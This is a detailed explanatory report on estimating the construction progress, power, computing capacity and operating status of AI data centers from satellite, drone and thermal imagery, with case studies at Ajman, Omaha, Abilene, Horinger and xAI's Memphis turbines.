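A picture taken during construction can be easier to interpret than one of the finished building. The Federation of American Scientists divides the work into eight stages but mostly does not define their visible signs. Its pictures of the Ajman site show several of these stages. The table's signs for cladding and commissioning are inferences from the kind of work involved.

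| Stage | What an analyst sees from above | Pictures needed |
|---|---|---|
| Site clearing | Bare ground, fences, vehicles and storage units | Free 10-metre pictures show the bare ground |
| Data hall planning | The outline of the plot and the first roads | 10-metre pictures show the outline |
| Foundation work | A dark base layer, then pale concrete slabs | Sharper than 1 metre to judge progress |
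| Steel framing | Thin metal frames above the slabs | Sharper than 1 metre |
| Roofing | An even surface that hides the frames and slabs | 10-metre pictures are usually enough |
| Cladding | Walls closing up, best seen at a slant | Sharper than 1 metre |
| Ventilation, substations and cooling | Rows of cooling units and a yard or building for transformers | 50 cm, or 30 cm for small fans |
| Commissioning | Almost no change in shape | Ordinary pictures are rarely enough |

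Construction stages overlap. Builders may be putting up steel at one end of a hall while the other end is still bare foundation, and a campus with several halls can be at several stages at once. Recording a stage for each building, or even each part of a building, is therefore better than recording one for the whole site.

Each picture also shows only whether something happened before or after it was taken. At Ajman, a sharp picture from 22 August 2025 shows part of the foundation exposed, and a free one from 13 November shows the roof well advanced, so most of the roofing was done in those 83 days. More frequent pictures would narrow the range, which is why Epoch AI uses Sentinel-2 to date land clearing and new buildings.

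Construction can also pause, as the second phase of Fairwater did in January 2025. An analyst who had assumed a steady pace would have predicted its completion too early. Permits describe what a company plans to build and usually don't record pauses, so repeated imagery is valuable even at a well-documented site.

### Ajman: the announcements and the pictures

Khazna, part of the Abu Dhabi technology group G42, announced its Ajman data center on 15 October 2024. It planned 20 halls of 5 MW each and a footprint of 100,000 square metres, or about 1,000 pixels in a Sentinel-2 image. Zawya's *The largest single building data center in the UAE at 100MW* and The National's *Abu Dhabi's Khazna unveils UAE's largest data centre* (2024) both repeat Khazna's promise that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, so neither independently confirms the date.

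Khazna also said it would finish within 15 months. Fifteen months from the announcement would be January 2026, which is after the promised quarter. Counting back from that quarter gives a start between April and June 2024, and the picture from 3 May 2024 already shows the two fenced construction yards. The company was therefore probably counting from the spring, several months before it announced the project.

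Another building in the same picture could mislead anyone applying the three-feature test. The white-roofed rectangular building to the northwest houses a power station belonging to EtihadWE, the local water and electricity company. It was there before the data center, so it was not a sign that one was coming. According to Zawya, though, EtihadWE was going to be the data center's main electricity supplier. The building may well have become part of the site's power supply, but the pictures alone don't show whether it did.

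Khazna's next claim was accurate. On 15 October it said it had broken ground, and a Sentinel-2 image from the day before shows the plot's outline and a dark line inside it. At the image's 10-metre resolution, the Federation of American Scientists could tell only that something had disturbed the ground along the line. A sharper image from 16 November showed that the line was the start of a paved road.

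The best-known discrepancy is Khazna's claim on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures were complete. A picture from 3 April showed unfinished foundations, and later pictures rule out the possibility that the steel went up in the 18 days between. On 28 May and 10 June, workers were still laying pale material, probably concrete slabs, over a dark base layer. The thin metal frames neared completion only around 22 August, four months after the claim, and the eastern end still had none.

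Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", as the federation acknowledges. For example, the steel may have been made but not yet put up. Nothing in the pictures supports that reading, though, and most people would have taken the announcement to mean that a frame was standing. The pictures prove that no complete frame existed in April, but they don't show whether the company was exaggerating, using words loosely or repeating a contractor's mistake.

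The same announcement also moved the opening date. In a single sentence, carried by TradeArabia, it described the steel as complete and gave a new date of December 2026 for the "initial project phase", at least 15 months later than the old one. Data Center Dynamics' *Khazna breaks ground on two data centers in Abu Dhabi* repeats both claims without comment. A careful reader could have learned of the delay from the text alone, and needed satellite pictures only to discover that the steel claim was wrong. The rest of a company's announcement can therefore be useful even when one claim in it is false.

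The original date was never very plausible. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning. Counting from the yards of May 2024, that gives a completion date between November 2025 and November 2026. The range would start earlier only if Khazna had conceived the project well before it fenced the land. On 13 November 2025, after the promised quarter had ended, builders were still working on the roof.

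Khazna has also announced that the site earned a Tier III certificate, a rating for data centers that can keep running during maintenance. The statement on Business Wire mentions a "globally certified design". A certifier can approve a design long before the building is finished, so an analyst shouldn't count the certificate as evidence of any construction stage.

The Ajman site was still unfinished in December 2026. *UAE–US AI Campus* (Nagraj, 2026) reported on 8 December that the developer was "set to deliver" it.

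### A second site by the same builder

Ajman is only one case. Khazna is also building Stargate UAE, a much larger site in Abu Dhabi that OpenAI is to use. In December 2025, the head of the state investor Mubadala promised that its first 200 MW would be ready in the third quarter of 2026 (The National, *Stargate UAE's first phase to be completed in third quarter of 2026*, 2025). A year later, Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus* described the first two buildings as finished but only now entering commissioning. That promise was also too optimistic, but by months rather than more than a year.

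Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate UAE* shows how an analyst can use one site to judge progress at another. A picture from 16 November 2025 showed both of the site's buildings partly constructed. Epoch AI judged them three to six months behind the Ajman building but progressing faster, and concluded that both sites would be running by December 2026. This estimate was closer than the official date, though perhaps slightly early, since commissioning had only just begun when December started. When Epoch AI last updated the entry a year after the picture was taken, it was still relying on that picture, its only sharp one of the site.

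The comparison also shows the risk of predicting an opening date from a construction stage. Workers began clearing the Abu Dhabi land in June 2025 and finished the two buildings about 18 months later. At Ajman, 31 months will have passed between the fenced yards and the planned completion in December 2026. Although both projects have the same builder and buildings of about 100 MW, an analyst who had used the pace of the earlier one to predict when the later one would be finished would have been wrong by about a year. Two sharp images of the later site, taken a few months apart, would have given a better estimate by showing the pace of construction there.

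### Why construction is easier to follow than operation

Construction changes several hectares of ground at a time, and the changes stay visible for months. After completion, the site changes little. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the only remaining signs of activity may be cars in the car park, which suggest that staff are on site but do not show that any computers are running.

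Construction is also easier to track than operation because an analyst can reconstruct two years of building work from archive images. Checking whether a site is running now usually requires a new image, perhaps from a sensor that records heat. Ordinary images sometimes show a fan in motion, as at Horinger, but they don't show how fast it is turning or how heavily the chips are being used.

There is often no clear moment when construction ends and operation begins. In October 2025, an unpaved yard at Colossus 1 held what were probably mobile containers for storage or building work, although the data center was already operating. At the Abu Dhabi site, by contrast, construction of the first two buildings ended before commissioning had properly begun. A finished roof with cooling equipment beside it therefore suggests that a building is already running or could be soon, but it doesn't establish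 a start date.

### What the foundations reveal

Before the roof goes on, a satellite can photograph the floor of a data hall. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that the foundations may show the planned rack layout, from which an analyst could estimate the number of rows and then the hall's capacity. Once the roof is on, only archived images can provide this information.

The layout is visible only briefly during construction. At Ajman, the published sharp pictures that show some foundation and no finished roof span less than five months, from 3 April to 22 August 2025, and by the end steel covered much of the floor. Anyone who might later want to know a site's layout should save pictures from this stage, even if the site seems unimportant then.

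Estimating a hall's rack count from its foundations is plausible but largely untested. The federation doesn't give a rack count for Ajman or compare such an estimate with the contents of a finished hall. An AI rack covers about half a square metre, or two pixels at 50 cm resolution, so an analyst would have to look for the repeated lines of whole rows rather than individual rack positions. Builders may also leave the floor plain and decide on the layout later.

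An analyst who correctly counted a hall's racks could still be wrong about its power capacity by a factor of ten, because an ordinary rack might draw 10 kilowatts and an AI rack 100. One of Ajman's 5 MW halls could power 500 such ordinary racks, but no more than about 50 of the AI racks. If the analyst knew the power from another source, the count might help to show whether the builders had designed the hall for AI.

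## Estimating power and computing capacity from cooling equipment

Counting cooling units avoids the main weakness of counting racks, because heat depends on how much power the computers use, not on how tightly the owner packs them. Owners also have good reason to buy roughly the cooling they need, since too little forces the chips to slow down in summer and too much wastes money. Denain of Epoch AI told 404 Media that cooling is "a very useful clue for figuring out the power consumption".

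### From fans to megawatts

In Epoch AI's method, the analyst first identifies the type of cooling equipment in an image, then counts the units. For air-cooled chillers, the analyst also counts the fans, because chillers with more fans generally remove more heat. For cooling towers, the analyst uses both the number and the diameter of the fans. The estimate can also use the floor space of the whole unit.

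To turn these measurements into megawatts, Epoch AI gathered specifications for hundreds of cooling products and fitted a regression, a formula that gives the typical capacity of products with the same visible features. It uses separate formulas for chillers and cooling towers. The analyst therefore doesn't need to know who made a unit or which model it is. Two more formulas lead from one unit to the whole site:

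IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of cooling units ÷ cooling overhead

total facility power = IT power × peak PUE

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the same equipment has to remove. Cooling capacity is therefore higher than IT power but lower than total facility power, so the overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE. At a site with a peak PUE of 1.4, 140 MW of cooling would support between 100 and 140 MW of computers.

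Epoch AI based its default values for peak PUE, 1.2 or 1.4, partly on published averages. The Uptime Institute reports 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW, and Google averaged 1.09 across its own in 2025. The peak should be slightly higher than these averages over time because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Peak PUE also tends to be higher with air cooling than with evaporative cooling. Choosing the wrong value makes the estimate of total power wrong but doesn't affect the estimate of IT power, which comes from the first formula.

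### One building in Omaha

One building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Its estimated cooling capacity is 210.5 MW based on Epoch AI's model, or about 30 MW per tower and 15 MW per fan.

A permit document gives the nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. By the industry's standard conversion, 3 gallons per minute make one cooling-tower ton, which is 15,000 British thermal units of heat per hour, or 4,396 watts:

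144,480 ÷ 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W = 211.7 MW

The two figures differ by about half a percent. That is closer than this kind of method should be expected to get, and part of the agreement is probably luck. The permit records water flow, which is only an indirect measure of heat. The standard conversion assumes that the water cools by 10 °F (5.6 °C) in the tower. If it cooled by only 8 °F, the same flow would carry away 169 MW.

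The permit confirms how much heat the towers can remove, but the computers inside may produce much less. With a peak PUE of 1.2, the first formula gives 175 to 210 MW of IT power for 210.5 MW of cooling. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists each building at 79 MW, and its timeline doesn't explain the gap. Google may keep some towers in reserve, or may have sized them for denser equipment later. Epoch AI may also have preferred other evidence, since it used regulatory filings for this site as well. An analyst using only the image would have estimated more than twice the listed value.

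### From megawatts to chips

Dividing IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the other equipment, then gives an estimate of the number of chips. If the 79 MW in one Omaha building supplied Nvidia B200 chips, like those at Abilene, the building would hold about 38,000 of them at 2.09 kW each. At 2.5 H100e per chip, they would be equivalent to about 94,000 H100e.

But Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Epoch AI thinks the Omaha buildings contain several generations of them. Epoch AI usually has no hardware details for a site, so it infers the chips from estimates of what each company owned at the time, assuming that a chip goes into service one quarter after its sale. It infers that a Google data center running in early 2026 has a mix of TPU v6e and TPU v7, and that a Microsoft data center running by mid-2025 has B200s. For chips from companies other than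 Nvidia, it multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74 to cover the rest of the equipment. That factor comes from an Nvidia server, so it is only approximate for Google's chips.

The assumed chip type greatly affects the estimate of computing capacity. Epoch AI gives all five Omaha buildings, including two that are only projected, the same IT power.

| Omaha building | Start of operation | IT power | Computing capacity added | Power per H100e |
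|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | April 2024 | 79 MW | 40,000 H100e | 2.0 kW |
| 2 | November 2024 | 79 MW | 48,000 H100e | 1.6 kW |
| 3 | June 2026 (estimate) | 79 MW | 111,000 H100e | 0.71 kW |
| 4 | January 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 304,000 H100e | 0.26 kW |
| 5 | July 2028 (projection) | 79 MW | 401,000 H100e | 0.20 kW |

The last two rows depend on guesses about chips that Google hasn't installed yet, so they deserve little weight. But computing capacity nearly triples between the first and third buildings with no change in power. An analyst who misdates a building's opening by a year may therefore assume the wrong generation of chips. The estimate would be wrong in the same way if Google later replaced the chips in an old building, and the replacement might not be visible from outside.

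Epoch AI's figures for the chips xAI owns come from its analysis of xAI's data centers, so using them to estimate what those data centers contain would be circular. Epoch AI says it relies only on the ownership data that comes from other sources.

Another assumption is that all the IT power goes to AI. An observer who estimates the computing capacity of a mixed-use building from its cooling equipment will count ordinary servers as AI chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* includes AI-only data centers among the measures a treaty could require, partly because other power-hungry computing in the same building would defeat checks based on power draw.

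Published chip figures can also mislead by a factor of two. Nvidia normally quotes speeds "with sparsity", a technique that doubles the quoted speed by skipping part of the arithmetic but doesn't apply to most uses, so Epoch AI halves those speeds. Chip counts can be ambiguous too. Nvidia's GB200 "superchip" contains two B200s, but when industry sources report 50,000 "GB200 NVL72 chips", they usually mean 50,000 B200s. Counting each one as two B200s would double the estimate of the site's size.

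When the number of chips is known, running the same calculation backwards gives the IT power. Epoch AI trusts this estimate more than one based on cooling equipment, but chip counts are harder to get. They are mainly useful for testing the cooling model at the few sites where they are known.

### How far off the estimates can be

Product specifications suggest that a site's real cooling capacity could be twice the model's prediction or half of it. How much heat a unit removes depends on how its owner runs it, and images don't show some of those choices. The Federation of American Scientists gives the example of fan speed.

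In practice, Epoch AI has seen smaller errors. It obtained the true cooling capacity in two cases, and its estimates were nearly perfect in both. In other cases, the model's predictions were between 77% and 118% of a reference value, such as IT power calculated from the number of chips. If the model estimates 100 MW for a site, errors in this range would put the reference value between about 85 and 130 MW.

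This range probably understates the model's error. Epoch AI acknowledges that the largest error was higher before it tuned the model, partly on the same reference data. A fair test would use sites left out of the tuning. Some of the reference values are themselves estimates, so a close match could mean that both numbers are wrong in the same direction.

The more cautious figure, that 80% of IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, is the better one to use. If a site is estimated at 100 MW, there is an 80% chance that its true IT power is between 71 and 140 MW. If the same error rate held across the 99 sites in the database, about 20 estimates would be off by more than a factor of 1.4, and a reader couldn't tell which. Errors partly cancel when estimates for many sites are added together, but an error common to all of them does not, such as one from a regression that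 overestimates power for one type of cooling tower.

Colossus 1 has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, so an analyst has to use both regressions. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the resulting estimates range from about 200 to 500 MW, consistent with the published expectation of 300 MW. The range would also fit 250 or 450 MW, so this match is weak evidence for the method.

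### Abilene and Fairwater

Other evidence can narrow the range. Epoch AI has six sources on the power of Stargate Abilene. Some are direct reports of capacity, and others are results from its own cooling and chip models. They put total facility power at 139 to 190 MW per building. Epoch AI chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy and consistent value, which fits the 103 MW of IT power it lists for each building.

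The highest of the six values is 1.37 times the lowest, which is good agreement by the standards of this field. But across eight buildings, the difference comes to about 400 MW, more than all the computers at Colossus 1 can draw. Epoch AI chose a value well below the middle of the range, so it did not simply take an average. Weighing the sources makes sense, because a substation or a cooling plant may have spare capacity that the computers never use, but another analyst could defend 160 MW from the same evidence. The six sources also may not be independent. Crusoe, the site's developer, published both a power capacity and a number of GPUs in one 2024 report. If both figures are among the six, a mistake in Crusoe's plans could affect them both.

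For American sites without such disclosures, air quality permits are often the best check. They list the number and capacity of the backup generators, and many owners install enough to run the whole site at peak demand. Fewer of the largest AI data centers now do this, so an estimate based on their generators can be too low. A recent image of the cooling equipment also shows what the owner has installed, which a permit can't.

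Epoch AI's first estimate for Microsoft's Fairwater site, 1.5 GW, was far too high because it applied a formula for cooling towers to air-cooled condensers. A cooling tower evaporates water, which takes up far more heat than warming the air does. Each cooling-tower fan in Omaha has an opening of about 24 square metres and removes 15 MW of heat. To remove that much heat with dry air that warms by 15 °C on the way through, the fan would have to blow at about 35 metres per second, which is hurricane speed. Real fans blow much more slowly, so dry equipment of the same size removes only a fraction of the heat.

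The same mistake at a site with a quarter as many fans would have given an estimate of 375 MW, which is not obviously absurd and might well have gone into the database.

Unfamiliar designs increase this risk. *We Visited China's Stargate in Inner Mongolia* (Tan, Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues, 2026) describes a campus called Galaxy, which has a planned IT power of up to 800 MW and a cooling system without central chillers. An analyst looking for chillers there might count the wrong equipment or find nothing to count. Epoch AI's cooling model does not cover Amazon's standard buildings.

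### Horinger: a site with few documents

The method matters most in countries where there are few permits to read, most obviously China. Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026), in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, explain that the biggest tenant of Chinese data centers files no annual report with American regulators, that several of the largest landlords have never listed on a stock exchange, and that most of the primary sources are in Chinese. Published estimates of the country's data center capacity differ by a factor of 15, though differences in definition may account for some of that. An estimate within a factor of 1.4 for a single site is precise by comparison.

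Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, apply the cooling model to Huawei's campus in Inner Mongolia. Its three zones contain nearly identical three-storey buildings. In an image from August 2026, one building in the North zone has three cooling towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and the building next to it has no discernible cooling equipment. The buildings in the South zone have many more units. A bare roof can mean that construction isn't finished, but the equipment in both zones had not changed for at least six months. Cottier and Bye concluded that the North zone was unlikely to house powerful AI chips and left it out of their estimate. Huawei's own documents provide some evidence that the rest of the campus is for AI, since they mention servers designed mainly for training and running large models.

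The cooling model gave 286 MW of IT power for the four remaining buildings, which all appeared complete. The site's database entry is lower, at 170 MW for the three buildings already running and 216 MW once the fourth opens. The difference seems to arise because Epoch AI multiplies each building's capacity by about 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the Horinger New Area. Applying that percentage to 286 MW gives 217 MW.

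This step is open to question because the 76% describes the whole district, and Huawei's AI halls could be fuller or emptier than average. Epoch AI's general formulas also leave out this step, so the IT power of Horinger isn't quite comparable with that of an American site. Without the reduction, the three running buildings would have about 224 MW and 107,000 H100e, a third more than the published figures.

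Epoch AI estimates the power of the three running buildings at 42, 45 and 83 MW, although they look much alike. Counting buildings would therefore have been a poor substitute for counting cooling units.

The chips are easier to guess here than at most sites because Huawei makes its own. Cottier and Bye started from estimates of Huawei's chip sales over time and assumed four months between sale and use. They infer that the first building holds mostly Ascend 910C chips with some older 910Bs, and that the others hold only 910Cs. They estimate that about 105,000 910Cs and 8,000 910Bs are running in total. Huawei's disclosures suggest that a 910C is worth about 0.76 H100e, so the 910Cs provide about 80,000 H100e, and the 910Bs bring the total to about 81,000.

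The 90% interval runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e, a nearly fourfold range. An 80% interval for power alone would span only a factor of two. Much of the remaining uncertainty presumably comes from the chips and how full the racks are.

Cottier and Bye also compared their chip count with Huawei's sales. Huawei had sold an estimated 907,000 910Cs by the end of March 2026, and Horinger would have used about 11% of that number by August. That share is plausible for one of the largest sites in China, but the comparison would reveal an error only if the estimate were more than eight times too high, because only then would Horinger need more 910Cs than Huawei had sold.

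The main finding is that Horinger has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. This finding is fairly safe despite the assumptions, because even the top of Horinger's interval would raise the share only to about 12%. Rankings within China are less certain. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* estimates that another site in Inner Mongolia has 221 MW of power and the computing capacity of 123,000 H100 equivalents, which is about 50% more than the estimate for Horinger but still within Horinger's interval.

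The Ulanqab entry also shows how much an estimate of computing capacity depends on which chips the site is assumed to use. Epoch AI lists ByteDance only as a possible owner and assumes that the site uses 910Cs. If the same 221 MW supplied Nvidia B200s, the site would have about 264,000 H100e, more than twice the estimate for 910Cs. Chip sales and American export controls make B200s unlikely, but images of the roof provide no evidence against them.

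Epoch AI bases its estimate for a Horinger building still under construction on a report that the building can hold 100,000 chips. It applies the same 76%, assumes the chips will be Ascend 950DTs, and projects an additional 135 MW and 37,000 H100e for February 2028. That is about half an H100e per chip, less than for the older 910C.

### The objection from Heim and Pilz

According to the Federation of American Scientists' summary, Heim and Pilz raised doubts in 2024 about determining the number of chips, their type and the power they consume. They are plainly right about chip type. Nothing on the roof in Omaha distinguishes one generation of TPU from the next, and Epoch AI gets the type from sales and ownership data. The number of chips is calculated from the type and the power, so a mistake about the type also makes the number wrong.

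The Federation of American Scientists concedes the point about indoor hardware but replies that imagery is still valuable for independently verifying visible infrastructure and construction progress, and for broadly estimating capacity. Heim and Pilz doubted that satellites could track computing power, whereas the federation mostly defends them as a way to check on buildings. The federation also accepts that the cooling method gives only approximate capacity, not the energy in use. A site has the same number of cooling towers whether its chips are busy or idle, so the objection about power consumption stands.

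The case for estimating capacity is stronger than it was in 2024, because Epoch AI has since compared its model with reference values and published the errors. But Epoch AI can infer chips from power only because most of its sites have a known or probable owner.

A covert data center might offer no such help. If an analyst estimated a site's IT power at 100 MW but did not know whose chips were inside, the site could hold about 48,000 H100e at Horinger's 2.1 kW per H100e, or 140,000 at the 0.71 kW of Omaha's third building. Allowing for an error of a factor of 1.4 either way in the power estimate widens the range to 34,000 to 197,000 H100e. The analyst could conclude that the site is large, but not whether its owner had broken a treaty limit of 100,000 H100e.

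## Telling whether a site is running from its heat

A data center gives off a lot of heat only when it is drawing power, so thermal images can help show whether a finished one is running. They work well for gas turbines, fairly well for chillers, and much less well for the building as a whole.

### What a thermal sensor measures

Warmer surfaces emit more infrared radiation, so software can convert a thermal sensor's readings into temperatures. These are the temperatures of surfaces visible from above, such as a roof, a lawn or the top of a chiller. They don't measure how much heat the site releases.

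A data center's roof is insulated, and its cooling system carries nearly all the heat out as warm air or water vapour. Satellite sensors mostly miss the warm air because, to observe the ground, they use wavelengths at which air is almost transparent. They detect the heat indirectly, from the fans, grilles and casings that the air warms on its way out. Heat from cooling towers is harder to detect than heat from chillers because much of it leaves by evaporation.

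The warm air also mixes quickly with its surroundings. Arizona State University's *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026) describes a peer-reviewed study in which David Sailor and two colleagues drove cars with temperature sensors around four data centers near Phoenix. The sites ranged from 36 to 169 MW and mainly used air cooling. Air left the cooling equipment 8 to 14 °C warmer than the air around it, but the neighbourhoods downwind were on average only 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than those upwind. The researchers detected the warming up to about 500 metres away. An analyst is therefore most likely to see the heat at the cooling equipment.

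### Why night images matter

Suppose a 100 MW data center covers 10 hectares, or 100,000 square metres:

100,000,000 W ÷ 100,000 m² = 1,000 W/m²

That is about as much as the midday summer sun delivers, according to Sailor's figures in Facilities Dive. Sailor puts the heat from a good-sized data center at 2,000 to 6,000 W/m². The figure depends heavily on which area the analyst divides by. One Abilene hall has 103 MW of IT power on 45,000 square metres, or about 2,300 W/m², but the whole campus averages about 235 W/m².

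A data center's heat is harder to see than these figures suggest. In a light breeze, an outdoor surface loses roughly 10 to 15 watts per square metre for each degree it warms, according to Masley, a blogger who writes about the environmental effects of AI. At a middle value of 12.5, a roof that had to shed 1,000 W/m² would be 80 °C hotter than normal. If only 2% of that heat leaked through the roof, it would be 1.6 °C hotter. A pale roof that reflects 70% of the midday sun still absorbs 300 W/m², enough to warm it by 24 °C. In this example, the sun warms the roof 15 times as much as the computers do, though the sun's effect varies with dust, wind and paint.

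A data center's computers keep producing heat at night, when the sun no longer warms the site. *Partial recovery of meter-scale surface weather* (2026) notes that surface and air temperatures follow each other more closely at night, and that the daytime gap is largest over bare ground and in cities. A warm bank of coolers is therefore easier to pick out at night, when fewer surfaces around it are hot from the sun. Concrete takes hours to release the heat it stored during the day, so the best time to look is shortly before dawn.

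A single temperature reading is hard to interpret. *HeatMat* (2026) compared a simulation of a Detroit district with a Landsat thermal image. The pattern of warm and cool places matched, but the absolute temperatures did not, which *HeatMat* attributes to missing corrections in the satellite data. One of these is for emissivity, how readily a material gives off radiation. Bare metal has a low emissivity, so it can look colder than it is.

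Most of these errors cancel if the analyst compares the data center with a similar building nearby, both before and after the supposed start of operation:

signal = (hall − warehouse) after − (hall − warehouse) before

If a data hall's roof was 1 °C warmer than a nearby warehouse's on clear nights before the hall opened and 4 °C warmer afterwards, the signal is 3 °C. Comparing the two roofs on the same nights removes the effect of the weather, and comparing with the earlier images removes any permanent difference between the roofs. The comparison needs several nights both before and after opening, since one unusual night could produce a difference of a few degrees by itself.

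### From 100-metre to 3.5-metre pixels

Landsat's free thermal images are the easiest to get. Landsat 8 and Landsat 9 each return to a place every 16 days. USGS's *Landsat 8-9 Operational Land Imager and Thermal Infrared Sensor Collection 2 Level-1* gives an eight-day offset between them, so one of them passes every eight days. Most of their images are taken during the day, when the sun interferes most. The downloaded files have 30-metre pixels, but *Surface Temperature Satellite Data*, a guide from Indonesia's mapping agency, Badan Informasi Geospasial, explains that these are resampled from 100-metre measurements, so they contain no extra detail.

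Two other systems are somewhat sharper. ECOSTRESS, on the International Space Station, has 70-metre pixels. The company constellr has two SkyBee satellites with 30-metre pixels. The European Space Agency (ESA) says they can observe a place every day and a half, by day and night.

HotSat-2, owned by the British company SatVu, takes much sharper images than any of these. Each image covers 16 square kilometres, easily enough for the whole Abilene campus.

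| Instrument | Pixel width | Pixels on one Abilene hall | Time between passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landsat 8 and 9 | 100 m | 4 or 5 | 8 days |
| ECOSTRESS | 70 m | 9 | About 4 days |
| SkyBee-1 and SkyBee-2 | 30 m | 50 | 1.5 days |
| HotSat-2 | 3.5 m | About 3,700 | Up to 20 passes a day planned, with more satellites |

Pixel size matters because each pixel shows the average of everything inside it. A bank of coolers that covers 1,000 square metres and is 10 °C warmer than its surroundings fills a tenth of a Landsat pixel and raises the reading by about 1 °C. If the bank is split evenly among four pixels, it raises each reading by only about a quarter of a degree. A HotSat-2 image would have about 80 pixels on the same coolers, most of them showing nearly the full 10 °C difference. Landsat might show that something on the site had become warmer, while HotSat-2 could show which row of coolers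 it was.

HotSat-2 has a mid-wave infrared sensor, which is especially good at detecting hot objects such as exhaust stacks. By day the sensor also picks up some reflected sunlight, which is another reason to prefer night images. The satellite has begun commercial operations, but its first published images, in SatVu's *First light, real insight* (2026), show two refineries and a gas liquefaction plant. A data center's coolers are much fainter than any of these.

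### What the companies have shown

SatVu's best-known image of a data center shows a bitcoin mine in Rockdale, Texas. Bitcoin mines use specialised chips to earn cryptocurrency, and they give off heat as AI data centers do. SatVu says in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* (2026) that the image shows which parts of the electrical yard are active. The company also claims that the image distinguishes running parts of the campus from dormant ones, according to Lagonsin's *SatVu maps crypto miners' heat from space in Texas* (2026).

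This is a vendor's evidence for its own product. SatVu did not name the facility, so the image is hard to check against the owner's records. The company also gives no error rate.

The image was also old. Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* explains that it came from HotSat-1, the company's first satellite, whose camera later failed. HotSat-1 worked only from June to December 2023, according to ESA's *About HotSat-1*, so in January 2026 SatVu was advertising a "near-real-time" view with an image at least two years old. The heat it shows is still real. But SatVu says its satellites can catch a site going live days or weeks before an announcement, and showing that would take a series of dated images and a confirmed opening date.

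SynMax's *Beyond the Visual* reports a more useful test, though SynMax is also selling a service. A drone took thermal images of a data center campus in Red Oak, Texas, where each building has a capacity of 52 MW. An industry database listed one building as under construction, with a start date of 28 February 2026, but the drone images showed it running on 21 January. Two more buildings were complete but not yet operating, which an ordinary picture might not have revealed.

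The drone flight established only the latest date the building could have started running. SynMax's model, based on construction progress, had given a median estimate of July 2025 for the same building, and the drone images don't show how long it had been running. SynMax charges $1,000 for a visit, which is cheap compared with many satellite images, but somebody has to be able to fly a drone nearby.

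### Does the land around a data center warm up?

Independent evidence from satellites is more limited. In a University of Wisconsin–Madison poster, Friedland (2025) examined Landsat 8 thermal images of the QTS Atlanta 1 data center from the first half of 2022 and found the building visibly hotter than the structures around it. The poster gives no temperatures and no comparison with a period when the computers were off, so the roof itself could explain part of the difference.

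A much larger study, *The data heat island effect* (Marinoni, Lio' and colleagues, 2026), used two decades of satellite measurements and found that land surface temperature rose by an average of 2 °C after a data center started operating. The computers may not have caused that rise, but if they did, an analyst could date the opening of almost any data center from free thermal data.

The data centers probably did not cause most of the measured warming. In *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect*, an analysis for the Uptime Institute, Judge (2026) points out that most of the 8,472 sites drew only about 10 to 20 MW. The thermal data had a resolution of 500 metres, so each pixel covered 250,000 square metres. If all the heat from a 15 MW site went into the ground within one pixel, that would be 60 W/m², or about 5 °C of warming at 12.5 W/m² per degree. Masley estimates that only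 2 to 5% of a data center's heat reaches the ground nearby. Applying that share to the pixel would give 0.1 to 0.24 °C of warming, though the estimate was meant for a wider area.

New roofs and paving are a simpler explanation for the warming. Masley assumes that built surfaces are 20 °C warmer than grass on a sunny day. Building over 25,000 square metres of grass, a tenth of the pixel, would then raise the pixel's average temperature by the full 2 °C without any heat from computers. *Is Green Enough?* (2025) found similar warming at Beijing's Daxing airport, where surface temperatures rose sharply between 2014 and 2019 as builders replaced farmland with runways and terminals.

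The temperature rose abruptly around the date each site became operational, not gradually during construction. Masley first attributed the jump to roofs and car parks finished in the last weeks before opening, but withdrew the part about roofs after readers objected, and calls the pattern "a deep mystery". Waste heat doesn't explain it well either, because operators usually fill their halls with servers over months or years, and the measured temperature levelled off after about a year. The opening dates came from a database and may be imprecise. Comparing the sites with warehouses of the same size and age would show how much of the warming comes from the computers.

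### The Memphis turbines

The clearest public success of thermal imaging at an AI site involved the site's power supply. xAI started running Colossus 1 in Memphis in June 2024, before the local grid could fully power it, and brought in gas turbines to supply the rest. In January 2025 it applied for air permits for 15 turbines it described as permanent.

The Southern Environmental Law Center, which represents community groups, obtained photographs from a March flight over the site, which showed 35 turbines. Its *New images reveal Elon Musk’s xAI datacenter has nearly doubled its number* (2025), published on 9 April, put the turbines' combined capacity at 422 MW, almost the same as that of a gas power plant in nearby Brownsville. None of the turbines had a permit at that point.

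Counting the turbines did not show how many were running. HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution* reports that Memphis's mayor, Paul Young, said xAI had told him it was operating only 15. An ordinary photograph couldn't disprove that, because an idle turbine looks much like a working one. The law center commissioned a second flight in April, this time with a thermal camera. DeSmog's *xAI Data Center Emits Plumes of Pollution, New Video Shows* (2025) reports that 33 of the 35 turbines were giving off heat.

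This is strong evidence because turbines are unusually easy to detect by their heat. Their exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air, while the coolers in Phoenix blew out air that was at most 14 °C warmer. The camera also flew close enough to distinguish individual turbines. But the survey recorded only one moment and did not measure output, since a turbine at half power is still very hot. The 422 MW is therefore an upper limit on what the turbines were generating.

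The images did not show whether xAI had broken the law. Willison, a software developer and blogger, quotes an argument made on the company's behalf that temporary equipment needs no permit for up to 364 days. The law center rejected this argument, and the dispute went to regulators and the courts.

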